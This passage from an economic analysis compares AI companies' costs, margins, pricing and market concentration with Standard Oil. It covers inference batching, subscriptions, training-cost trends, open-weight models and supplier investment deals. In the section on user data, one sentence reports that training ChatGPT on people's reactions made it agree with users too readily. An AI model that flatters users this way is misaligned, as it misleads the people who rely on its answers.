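Anthropic's prices therefore covered the computing cost of its answers on average, even on the least favourable assumption. The true margins are somewhat lower than those in the table, because serving customers involves other costs, such as payments to the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through these marketplaces, and Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company.

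Before the accounts became public, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That estimate now looks low, unless other costs of serving customers were at least 8% of revenue.

The same method can't show whether Anthropic made money on inference in early 2025. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in that period, so it made money on inference if inference used less than about 40% of its computing. Similarly, OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 covered inference if inference made up less than about 48% of its costs.

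### Why an answer gets cheaper as users multiply

To write a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory and then do arithmetic with them. If only one person is using the model, the chip spends nearly all its time fetching. But the chip can use each weight it fetches for many people's requests at once, which engineers call batching.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and runs on a server that rents for $36 an hour, or 1 cent a second. The numbers are invented but realistic.

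1. The server reads 20 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 5 milliseconds to fetch all the weights.
2. By Hao and Merrill's formula, each token needs 2 × 100 billion operations. The server does 10,000 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds.
3. The server fetches and calculates at the same time, so each pass through the model takes as long as the slower of the two.

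Each pass produces one token for every request that shares it.

| Requests sharing a pass | Time per pass | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ms | 200 | $50.00 |
| 10 | 5 ms | 2,000 | $5.00 |
| 100 | 5 ms | 20,000 | $0.50 |
| 250 | 5 ms | 50,000 | $0.20 |
| 1,000 | 20 ms | 50,000 | $0.20 |

The cost per token falls by 99.6% as the number of requests processed together grows from 1 to 250. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than fetching data from memory, so adding requests makes everyone wait longer without making tokens cheaper.

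Batching also helps explain why reading is cheaper than writing. A model can process many tokens of a question in one pass but must write its answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges five times as much for writing as for reading on its Opus models, and OpenAI charges six times as much on two of its models.

Many large models need more requests than this example suggests because they use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights and uses 100 billion for each token. Different requests need different weights, so the provider must gather about 5,000 requests to make full use of them all. It would also need 20 servers to fetch the weights in the same 5 milliseconds. The lowest cost would again be $0.20 per million tokens, but the smallest installation that could reach it would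 cost $720 an hour, or $6.3 million a year. Long conversations reduce the savings because the chips must also fetch a separate record of each one.

### Busy chips and custom chips

Pooling many customers' requests brings a second saving, because a larger provider needs proportionally less spare capacity. If people send requests independently, the usual swing in the number of requests grows only as the square root of the average. A provider that keeps spare capacity equal to three times that square root needs 30% extra for an average of 100 simultaneous requests, 3% for 10,000, and 0.3% for a million.

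But customers tend to use AI at the same times, since most offices in a country close at about the same hour. A provider whose chips are busy half the time pays twice as much per answer as one whose chips are always busy. By comparison, idle capacity raised American refineries' fixed costs per barrel by only 28% in 1884. An AI provider can fill the quiet hours by serving customers on other continents or training new models. It can also discount work that the customer doesn't need immediately, as Anthropic does.

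A very large buyer can also design its own chips. If a design costs $500 million and makes computing 20% cheaper, it pays for itself once it has replaced $2.5 billion of ordinary computing. Anthropic spent that much on computing in less than four weeks in the third quarter, while a company that spends $100 million a year would need 25 years. Google already trains and runs its models on its own chips, and Sacra relays a report that Anthropic has a 15-person chip team. But Anthropic also rents chips that Google designed, so a company can get some of the benefit without paying for its own design.

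More efficient software also saves more money for companies that spend more on computing. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would save about $390 million a year if its engineers made computing 1% more efficient. A company that spends $100 million a year would save $1 million, perhaps enough to pay a few engineers. Standard Oil's improved barrel hoops likewise saved it more than they would have saved a smaller company, because it used more barrels.

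### How large does a provider have to be?

The table uses the model with 2 trillion weights to estimate when each saving runs out.

| Source of the saving | Scale at which most of it runs out | Can a mid-sized provider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Batching | About $6 million a year of computing for each model | Yes, for popular models |
| Pooling random demand | About $13 million a year, or 10,000 simultaneous requests | Yes |
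| Filling quiet hours | Customers in several time zones | Partly |
| Custom chips | A few billion dollars over the life of the design | Only by renting them |
| Better software | Never entirely | Partly, by using published methods |

An installation that costs $6.3 million a year is about one six-thousandth of Anthropic's computing bill at its third-quarter rate, whereas an efficient refinery in 1884 needed about one twenty-fifth of the American market. The minimum efficient scale of inference is therefore very small, at least for batching, which brings by far the largest saving.

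Independent hosts seem to be large enough to run very large models that they didn't train. The Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download its model Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and Sacra reports that American hosts such as Fireworks sell access to it. These hosts may not all be profitable. They also need enough requests for each model they offer, so a host with fifty rarely used models would have much higher costs per request than one with a few popular models.

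A small provider can also rent computers only when it needs them, so that the data centre's owner does the pooling. But short-term rental can be expensive when chips are scarce, as Anthropic's third quarter shows. Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, which is cheaper but leaves it paying for idle chips if customers don't come. Strauss and O'Reilly compare this to an airline leasing planes before it knows how many seats it will sell.

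Large providers probably keep a cost advantage of perhaps 20 or 30% from custom chips and better software. That would be similar to the cost gap between Standard's larger refineries and typical smaller ones.

### How fast are prices falling?

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reports that OpenAI cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% within 20 months of releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 4.5-fold a year.

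The newer models were also better. In a ranking based on which of two answers people prefer, the original GPT-4 scored 1186 and OpenAI's top model of November 2024 scored 1340, a gap that means people would be expected to choose the newer model's answer about 71% of the time. So the price of GPT-4's original level of ability fell at least as fast as the price of text.

Prices were still falling in 2026. According to Sacra, OpenAI cut prices aggressively to win over software developers. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 5% of second-quarter revenue.

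OpenAI's prices fell much faster after it released GPT-4 than costs and margins did in oil refining. Standard Oil's manufacturing costs took about 25 years to fall by at least 20 to 25%. At OpenAI's rate, prices fall that much in about two months. The refining margin on export kerosene fell by about three quarters between 1866 and 1879, which would take about eleven months at OpenAI's rate.

The comparison is imperfect because a lower price does not always mean a lower cost. A provider may cut its price because a smaller model can do the same work, because chips have improved, or because it has accepted a lower profit. Customers who want the most capable models may also pay more. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1, which is meant for demanding projects, at two and a half times the per-token price of Opus 5.5.

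A cost advantage is less valuable when costs fall this fast. If they fall 4.5-fold a year, a rival whose costs are twice as high is less than six months behind. A refiner with the same disadvantage in the 1880s could have waited decades for ordinary progress to close the gap. But the AI company reaches the leader's current costs only if it can use the same improvements, and by then the leader's costs will have fallen further.

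### Do free and flat-rate plans lose money?

In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra wrote that many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their variable costs. They added that it is hard to tell whether a price is below cost in a new industry with high fixed costs and uncertain demand. PitchBook now believes that the lowest prices in the market are below the cost of serving customers. This is hard to check because even Anthropic's filing omits the number of tokens the company processes and the cost per token.

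A free answer is priced below cost unless advertising pays for it. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and said in August that they were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. Sacra estimates that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so advertising earns about 2 cents per user per week.

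Two cents may pay for more than it seems. At the lowest cost in the batching example, a 500-token answer costs a hundredth of a cent, so 2 cents would cover about 200 of them. If a longer answer from a larger model costs half a cent, 2 cents would cover only four.

Free use can also be an ordinary free sample. If one free user in twenty later pays $20 a month and costs $10 to serve, the $10 profit covers 50 cents a month of free use for each of the twenty. The company could recover that cost without driving out a rival or raising its prices.

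Flat-rate subscriptions lose money on some customers by design. Anthropic's Claude Pro plan costs $20 a month. If serving a customer costs half of Anthropic's list price, the short question and answer described earlier costs 0.7 cents, and the agent's job costs $5. A subscriber would have to ask roughly 95 such questions a day to use up the $20, but a fifth agent job in a month would push the cost above it.

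Suppose a plan sells for $20 a month, and 90 of every 100 subscribers cost $5 a month to serve while the other 10 cost $100. The average cost is $14.50, so the plan makes money even though the heaviest users pay only a fifth of what they cost to serve. The company can cap their use or move them to a more expensive plan. Anthropic, for example, sells plans with higher limits at $100 and $200 a month.

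Subscriptions brought in only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic could therefore lose money on subscriptions and still have a healthy average margin overall, because of the customers who pay by the token.

A court would also have to decide what an answer costs. When Anthropic has idle chips that it has already agreed to pay for, another answer costs it little more than the electricity. When all its chips are busy, another answer may require renting more at high short-term prices. The same subscription price could therefore be above marginal cost at night and below it in the afternoon. Courts that use average variable cost would have to decide whether a computing contract signed a year ahead is a variable or fixed cost.

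### Could an AI company earn its losses back?

An AI company can recover its investment by charging more than inference costs until it has paid for training. Recoupment in the *Brooke Group* sense is harder because the company must first weaken its competitors.

A company has to recover the cost of training a model quickly, before competition lowers prices or the model becomes obsolete. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to train, brings in $500 million a month, and costs $200 million a month to run. At that rate, the company recovers the training cost in less than seven months. But if a rival releases an equally good model after four months and the price halves, the monthly profit falls from $300 million to $50 million. Recovering the remaining $800 million would then take another 16 months, and the model may be obsolete long before that.

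AI companies' customers can leave easily. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's long commitments to suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Spellbook, a legal software company, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began competing in its market. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, equal to about eleven weeks of sales at its third-quarter rate.

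Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This shows that they like the product, but not that they would stay if the price rose. Switching may become harder as businesses connect AI agents to more of their documents and software.

Competitors are also hard to remove. McGee pointed out that a bankrupt refiner's plant could reopen under a new owner. An open-weight model is even harder to remove, since anyone who has downloaded it can keep running it after its maker fails. If the surviving AI companies doubled their prices, independent hosts could offer the best open-weight models almost at once. Those models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they would limit prices for routine work more than for the hardest tasks.

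The best argument that recoupment is possible is that the first company to succeed at using AI to build better AI might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up, and could then charge high prices for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to build better AI this way, with Anthropic warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster AI progress. But its rivals are using AI in their research too, so faster progress could also shorten each model's commercial life.

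Hao and Merrill ask whether current spending on training makes sense for a profit-maximising company. In the version of their model that they treat as a weak starting assumption, companies are spending too much. The spending makes sense only if what customers will pay rises almost in proportion to an AI model's quality and companies don't run short of training data. The calculation assumes that the company has no competitors, so such spending would probably be even harder to justify for a company with several close rivals.

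Anthropic has made an even larger bet on growth. It has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing, and expects to incur about half of that before 2031, an average of about $105 billion a year. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that 70% of the contracts listed in its first filing can't be cancelled. If the $105 billion took 58% of revenue, as computing did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $180 billion a year in revenue, compared with $68 billion at its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, similarly concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

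Anthropic could plausibly reach that level without driving any competitor out of the market, because its prices already cover its running costs and its revenue grew 47% in the latest quarter. OpenAI is further from that level and would have to more than double its revenue without spending more just to break even. That still wouldn't recover any of the $21 billion it lost in 2025.

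## Will the costs of AI leave room for only a few firms, or one?

If the cost of training a leading AI model rises faster than what customers will pay, there will be room for fewer and fewer companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. But there may be room for many if others can cheaply match last year's model.

### The case for concentration

Before ChatGPT existed, the law professor Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some AI products may be natural monopolies, particularly those with very high development and computing costs and strong network effects. Narechania proposed regulating the rates and service of these products, as governments did with railways and electricity grids.

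Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the argument to large language models. They add that user data could improve a popular product and attract more users, until a small early lead became impossible to overcome. In some fields, they expect only one or a few models to emerge for each broad use, such as generating text or images.

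They want governments to write rules before that happens, because waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves. In Standard Oil's time, the Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railroads from carrying goods produced by companies in which they held a stake, to give them less reason to favour one shipper. Narechania and Sitaraman would similarly stop companies that control essential parts of the AI industry from competing with their own customers. They also propose equal access, price regulation and publicly owned alternatives.

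Korinek and Vipra point to economies of scope, which are savings from using one asset for several products. A company can sell the same model to edit text, find mistakes in code and plan holidays, so it spreads the cost of training it over many industries. They fear the market could "tip", as many markets for online platforms did. Those markets attracted many entrants, which lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge monopoly prices.

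Network effects are much weaker in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. Korinek and Vipra worry more about cost, because a market of a given size can support fewer companies as leading models become more expensive. But the market was also growing, and in 2024 they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster. The market could also end up with a handful of firms instead of one, which *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a set of notes on an interview with Narechania, calls a "natural oligopoly".

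### Why a larger market may not bring more firms

In a standard textbook model, N equal firms share total sales of S, so each sells S ÷ N. Prices fall as rivals multiply, and each firm keeps a fraction 1 ÷ N of its sales after paying its running costs. Its profit before fixed costs is therefore S ÷ N². Firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost, F, which gives

N = √(S ÷ F)

A larger market has room for more firms if F doesn't change, but if F rises in proportion to sales, the number of firms stays the same.

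| Yearly sales | Firms if the fixed cost stays at $1 billion | Firms if the fixed cost is always a sixteenth of sales |
|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | 4 | 4 |
| $64 billion | 8 | 4 |
| $256 billion | 16 | 4 |

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained why the fixed cost might rise. Technology imposes some fixed costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, but firms choose others, such as advertising and research, to win customers.

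Suppose a company could win an extra 10% of a market by spending another $1 billion a year on a better product, and would keep half of the extra revenue after running costs. In a market worth $10 billion a year, it would keep $0.5 billion, which is less than it spent. In a market worth $100 billion, it would keep $5 billion. Rivals would then have to match the spending or lose customers, so as the market grows, the extra revenue goes to more research instead of supporting more firms.

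Sutton first tested the idea on food companies, where advertising was the main cost of this kind, then applied it to research in a second book. *Technological concentrations* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of that book, says the outcome depends on how much a firm can gain from its research spending, which Sutton calls alpha. Drug companies spend heavily on research, but Sutton gives their industry a low alpha. A likely reason is that a better heart drug does not win customers from the makers of cancer drugs. The reviewers object that nobody can measure alpha directly, which makes the theory hard to test.

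Economies of scope suggest that AI has a high alpha, because a better general-purpose model can win customers in many industries at once. Alpha would be lower if customers wanted different models for different jobs.

The industry's growth so far fits Sutton's theory. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had sales at an annual rate of $108 billion, which implies growth of about 3.2-fold a year. Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing to train the leading models had been growing about 3.1-fold a year. If that trend continued, costs and sales rose together, though the two growth rates cover different periods, so the close match is partly luck. Meanwhile, the number of leading American companies hardly changed. In November 2024 the top four were OpenAI, Google,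 xAI and Anthropic, and Goldstein and Salib name the same four in 2026, with some doubt about xAI.

### Are training costs really large?

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs should be compared with the size of the market. They use rough figures for OpenAI: $1 billion to train a model, $5 billion to run it, and more than $10 billion of revenue. They argue that fixed costs in an industry with those figures are not high enough to keep others out.

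Their example still meets the definition of a natural monopoly, because one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would spend $7 billion, or 17% more. But revenue exceeds the cost of inference by $5 billion, enough to train five such models if prices to customers stayed the same. If competition cut those prices by a quarter and customers bought no more than before, $2.5 billion would remain, enough to train two models.

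Anthropic's accounts show much larger fixed costs. It spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to training and research, splitting the same customers between two companies that each did this work would raise total computing spending by 50%. Anthropic's $17.0 billion of sales that quarter did not quite cover the operating costs of even one such company.

Goldstein and Salib argue that such losses probably come from investing in growth and new models, not from the failure of earlier ones. But spending on new models has grown along with revenue, as Sutton would expect.

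### How cheaply can a follower catch up?

The more important part of Goldstein and Salib's reply is that most customers don't need the very best model. A company can wait for a leader to release one, then train something similar for much less. They give two reasons:

- Better methods keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that the cost halves every eight months.
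- Ability rises slowly with computing. A company has to multiply its computing many times over to double a model's performance, so one that spends a tenth as much may not be far behind.

They write that if the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, a second company could have built a competing line a few years later for a small fraction of what the first one paid.

But spending on the largest models has been doubling every eight months, according to another estimate they cite. The cost of matching an old model can fall while the cost of building a leading one rises. The table combines the two trends for a leading firm that spends $1 billion on a new model today.

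| How far behind the follower is | What the leader paid for that level | What the follower pays today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $595 million | $354 million |
| 8 months | $500 million | $250 million |
| 12 months | $354 million | $125 million |
| 24 months | $125 million | $16 million |

Goldstein and Salib say that matching the best model six months later "is cheap". On these figures, it costs more than a third of what the leader is spending now, although staying a year behind costs only an eighth. The follower's spending also has to grow as fast as the leader's. After two years, the leader would be spending $8 billion, and a company staying one year behind would have to spend $1 billion. For the railway comparison to match this, passengers would have to demand a faster line every year.

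Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model, while OpenAI spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, and V3 was much better. But V3 came out in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. If costs had halved every eight months, matching GPT-4 by then would still have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek's reported cost is about a third of that, so either the company cut costs faster than the trend or its figure left out some of the cost.

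Critics point out that the $5 million figure for V3 excludes the research DeepSeek needed to find such a cheap method. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but reply that OpenAI's figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now copy V3 for about $5 million. That is a good answer for a company that only wants another V3, but one that wants to keep following the leaders needs researchers to find the next saving, and they now have less published work to draw on. Korinek and Vipra note that AI companies shared most of their findings before ChatGPT and have published much less since.

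In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) compares V3 with OpenAI's later GPT-4.5, which cost 63 times as much to train. Du finds no significant difference in what American and Chinese companies pay for each unit of computing, and attributes the gap in training cost to DeepSeek's more efficient design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token. But the two models were not equally good, so some of the gap probably comes from OpenAI trying to build a better one.

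Du's price data suggest how long a lead stays valuable. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, which was about 19 times the price of ordinary models. A few months later, DeepSeek offered a similar model, R1, for $0.55. Then OpenAI released o3 at $10, and models of this kind again cost far more than others, about 23 times as much. Each comparison rests on very few models, but they fit both theories, since buyers were willing to pay a lot for quality and the leader had to keep producing something new to charge for it.

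### Do users make the model better?

Data from users' searches helped protect Google's monopoly. Goldstein and Salib doubt that data from chatbot users can do the same, because companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning. In this training, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem, and the company adjusts the model's weights to make successful reasoning more likely. Engineers have to supply good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, but they need little data from customers.

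User data can even make a model worse. In 2025, OpenAI found that training ChatGPT on people's reactions had made it agree with users too readily.

The competition between OpenAI and Anthropic supports this view. Anthropic had 70% more revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, even though ChatGPT has more than a billion users. If data from those users gave a decisive advantage, OpenAI should have pulled ahead. User data could matter more for jobs whose results are hard to check on a computer. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a model that learns electrical work by watching video and directing a person.

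Customers also learn from using a model, which may make them slower to leave it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company that builds a product on one model learns where the model fails and how to instruct it. If adapting a new model would cost $1 million but updating the familiar one would cost $400,000, a rival has to offer savings or improvements worth more than $600,000 to win the customer. In the paper's theoretical model, a developer may charge a low fee at first so that customers gain this experience. The lock-in weakens if customers can use the same knowledge with another model.

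Lock-in of this sort and differences between products could both help several companies keep their customers. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, while others prefer ChatGPT's mathematics. Many people might pay for both products.

### Could competition itself leave fewer firms?

Goldstein and Salib describe a possible future in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in revenue in 2045 but keep only 1% of it as profit, like a grocery chain. Competition would hold prices close to the cost of energy and computing, and most of the benefit would go to the rest of society.

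This is hard to reconcile with their example of the two ping-pong factories, neither of which could pay for itself under such competition. If prices barely cover the cost of running the models, each company has about $100 billion a year to train new ones. A training bill of $1 billion that doubled every eight months would pass $100 billion in less than five years. Either training costs stop rising long before 2045, or some of the four companies leave the market and the rest charge more.

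They do not think a few large firms would necessarily be bad. Citing the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but can still profit from what they invent. A leader that earns high profits for a few months before others catch up would be close to that ideal. They therefore advise governments to do nothing for now about market power in AI models, and especially not to regulate prices and quality as they would for a utility. Even experts disagree about how AI will develop, so a regulator would probably back the wrong approach.

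Narechania and Sitaraman's warning about delay still has some merit, because if one company did get far ahead of the others, a regulator that had waited for proof might find no competitors left to protect.

### What do market shares show?

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and five equal firms score 5 × 20², or 2,000. Squaring gives large firms much more weight than small ones.

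Du estimates that the concentration index for companies selling access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five. The main reason was that OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%, which cut its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156. DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The four largest firms together still had 81% of the market.

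Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", using a range of 1,500 to 2,500 for that category. Under the American competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines, however, the market was still highly concentrated, because it was above their threshold of 1,800.

The shares are uncertain because Du had no data on how much each company sold and relied on indirect measures. A company's share can also depend heavily on what is counted. If DeepSeek handled 13% of all tokens but charged a tenth as much per token as everyone else, it would have about 1.5% of the revenue.

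Revenue gives a different picture of the market in late 2026. Anthropic had third-quarter sales of $17.0 billion, and OpenAI had $10.0 billion. Those two companies alone would put the index above 1,800 unless their competitors together sold at least $19.5 billion in the same quarter. Revenue probably understates Google's importance, because Google doesn't have to rely on selling its models separately. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (PPC Land, October 2026).

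Whichever measure is right, the order of the companies has changed quickly. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. Anthropic was too small to have its own entry in the data Korinek and Vipra use, but less than three years later it had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) cites research finding that a model typically stays among the best for its price for only a few months. By contrast, no rival came close to passing Standard Oil in the four decades before its breakup.

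### Can open-weight models keep the market open?

American companies have begun to use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. A report by the Republican chairs of two congressional committees gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published models adapted from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba.

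Standard Oil's prices faced no comparable limit, because no independent refiner offered its plant to competitors for nothing.

Narechania and Sitaraman think people expect too much of open models. Linux is free, but it has not seriously challenged Windows on desktop computers, and the free browser Firefox trails those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Large companies can build free software into their own products, and some licences restrict competitors. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies to get Meta's permission for products with more than 700 million users.

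Developers can also stop releasing their weights. Meta gave away Llama through 2025, but Xu and colleagues report that it kept the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark, private. People can keep using the old Llama models, but those will fall further behind newer ones. New open models require someone to keep paying rising training costs, even though others can run the models for free.

Governments may also restrict the use of open-weight models. The committee chairs called the spread of Chinese models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, switching models is harder than the leading companies' critics and customers often assume, and the open-weight models already in use also create some lock-in.

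### When models help build the next model

An AI company can use its model to write code and run experiments for the next model, which Korinek and Vipra call an "intelligence feedback loop". They think this loop could give the leading company a monopoly if the research does not become harder too quickly. Standard Oil did not have this advantage, because kerosene did not help it design a better refinery.

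The leading companies now report that AI does a substantial part of this work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) examined research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's AI agents completed without help an estimated 46% of those they received in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to customers.

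When only part of the work is automated, the rest limits how much faster the whole can go. If Claude did 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Experiments also need computing time, which faster programming does not provide. But if the automated share rose to 90%, the same formula would give a tenfold speedup, so the effect could grow quickly.

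Whether the leader pulls away depends on what its competitors can use. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, meaning its follower would need six months to reach the leader's starting position at the old pace of research. The table shows their positions a year later.

| Leader's research speed | Follower's research speed | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to cover it |
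|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1.35 | 1.35 | 6 | 4.4 months |
| 1.35 | 1.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 months |
| 3 | 1.5 | 24 | 16 months |

If both companies speed up equally, the follower catches up sooner than before. A small difference in speed barely changes how long that takes. The lead grows enough to endanger the follower only if the leader's tools are much better than any the follower can get.

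Followers can get quite good tools because the leaders sell them. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices. A rival with 500 researchers who used the same amount for 250 days would pay $300 million a year. If running the models costs OpenAI half the list price, it would pay $150 million for the same work. The $150 million difference is less than 1% of what OpenAI spends in a quarter, so the markup alone would not hold back a well-funded competitor, though it would matter more to a small one.

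The larger danger is that a company keeps its best model for its own researchers. It might do so for a few months while testing the model, or for longer to stay ahead. Most of the evidence that leads last only a few months comes from before AI did much of the research, so it doesn't rule out this danger. But by late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had models that sped up their own work, so neither had a monopoly on the method.

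Withholding a model would also be expensive. If Anthropic stopped selling its best models, some of its customers would move to OpenAI or Google, and their money would help pay for a rival's research.

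## Do AI firms have Standard Oil's other advantages: favoured supply, buyouts and agreements?

Standard Oil got cheap freight from railroads that competed for its traffic. AI companies similarly depend on a few suppliers of computing. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run leading models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, along with chips that Google and AMD design. Most AI developers rent the machines from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell the use of them.

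AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the largest cloud providers, are in the best position to profit from AI because developers keep needing more computing. On that view, they can gain whichever developer wins.

Large buyers get better terms partly because they are cheaper to serve. A cloud provider has to order chips and arrange electricity long before it can sell computing. A customer that promises to pay for several years removes much of the risk that the chips will stand idle, as Standard's promise of sixty cars of oil a day let the Lake Shore Railroad plan its trains. Such a customer can also reserve chips before they become scarce, while a newcomer may have to rent at short notice and pay more.

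Access to computing could matter more in AI than cheap freight did in oil, at least while chips are scarce. Cheap freight was worth at most about a cent a gallon to Standard in the early 1870s, when the refining margin was about 8 cents. Suppose an AI developer spends 50 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing at long-term prices. If it had to pay 50% more for the same computing, it would spend 75 cents and have half as much left for everything else.

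### A rebate paid in shares

In October 2025, OpenAI and AMD made a deal that looked more like a railroad rebate. OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to use 6 gigawatts of electricity. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed the chips and AMD's share price reached certain targets.

If OpenAI spent $100 billion on the chips and the shares were worth $200 each, it would get back 32% of what it paid. The Cleveland refiner Alexander got back 15 of the 40 cents he paid to ship a barrel of crude, or 37.5%. Like the Lake Shore, AMD was trying to win business from a stronger competitor.

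The shares could work slightly like a drawback, because OpenAI would benefit when its rivals bought AMD chips. If it received all of the shares, OpenAI would own about a tenth of AMD. If AMD then made a 25% profit on $10 billion of sales to another developer, OpenAI's share of that profit would be $250 million, or 2.5% of what the rival had paid. That is a tiny fraction compared with the South Improvement Company's drawback, which would have been half of what an outsider paid in freight on crude to Cleveland.

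### When suppliers invest in their customers

Alhambra Partners, an investment adviser, describes how money circulates among cloud companies, AI developers and Nvidia. A cloud company invests in an AI developer and buys chips from Nvidia for that developer to rent. Nvidia then invests some of its profits in the developer, which spends the money on more computing. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

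Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker $4 billion to make. The chip maker gets its $10 billion back, so it has in effect paid $4 billion in manufacturing costs for shares in its customer. If the developer fails, the chip maker loses only that $4 billion. But if other customers would have paid $10 billion for the same chips, the investment cost the chip maker $10 billion.

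The developer gets money that a smaller competitor might not be able to raise, and the supplier gets a customer committed to its products. The developer still pays the full price, so it does not receive a discount.

In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission's staff reported on three such partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The investors also obtained various rights to share revenue, be consulted or limit the developer's dealings with others. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers and for other developers to get computing power and engineers.

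The staff also warned that a cloud company could learn confidential details of its partner's technology and business. The South Improvement Company would likewise have received copies of every oil waybill, from which a refiner could have learned about its competitors. A cloud company learns about its customer instead, which is dangerous mainly when the cloud company also sells a competing model, as Google and Microsoft do. The staff did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

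### Would a supplier gain by favouring one developer?

Granitz and Klein argue that the railroads favoured Standard because it policed their agreement to share traffic. No comparable agreement among cloud companies is publicly known. A chip maker has reason to want several healthy customers, since a developer that bought most of its chips could demand large discounts, a risk the railroads took with Standard.

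Suppliers' actions so far fit this reasoning. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and later in Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and agreed in October 2025 to supply it with up to a million Google-designed chips, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Claude. Anthropic also uses chips from Amazon and Nvidia.

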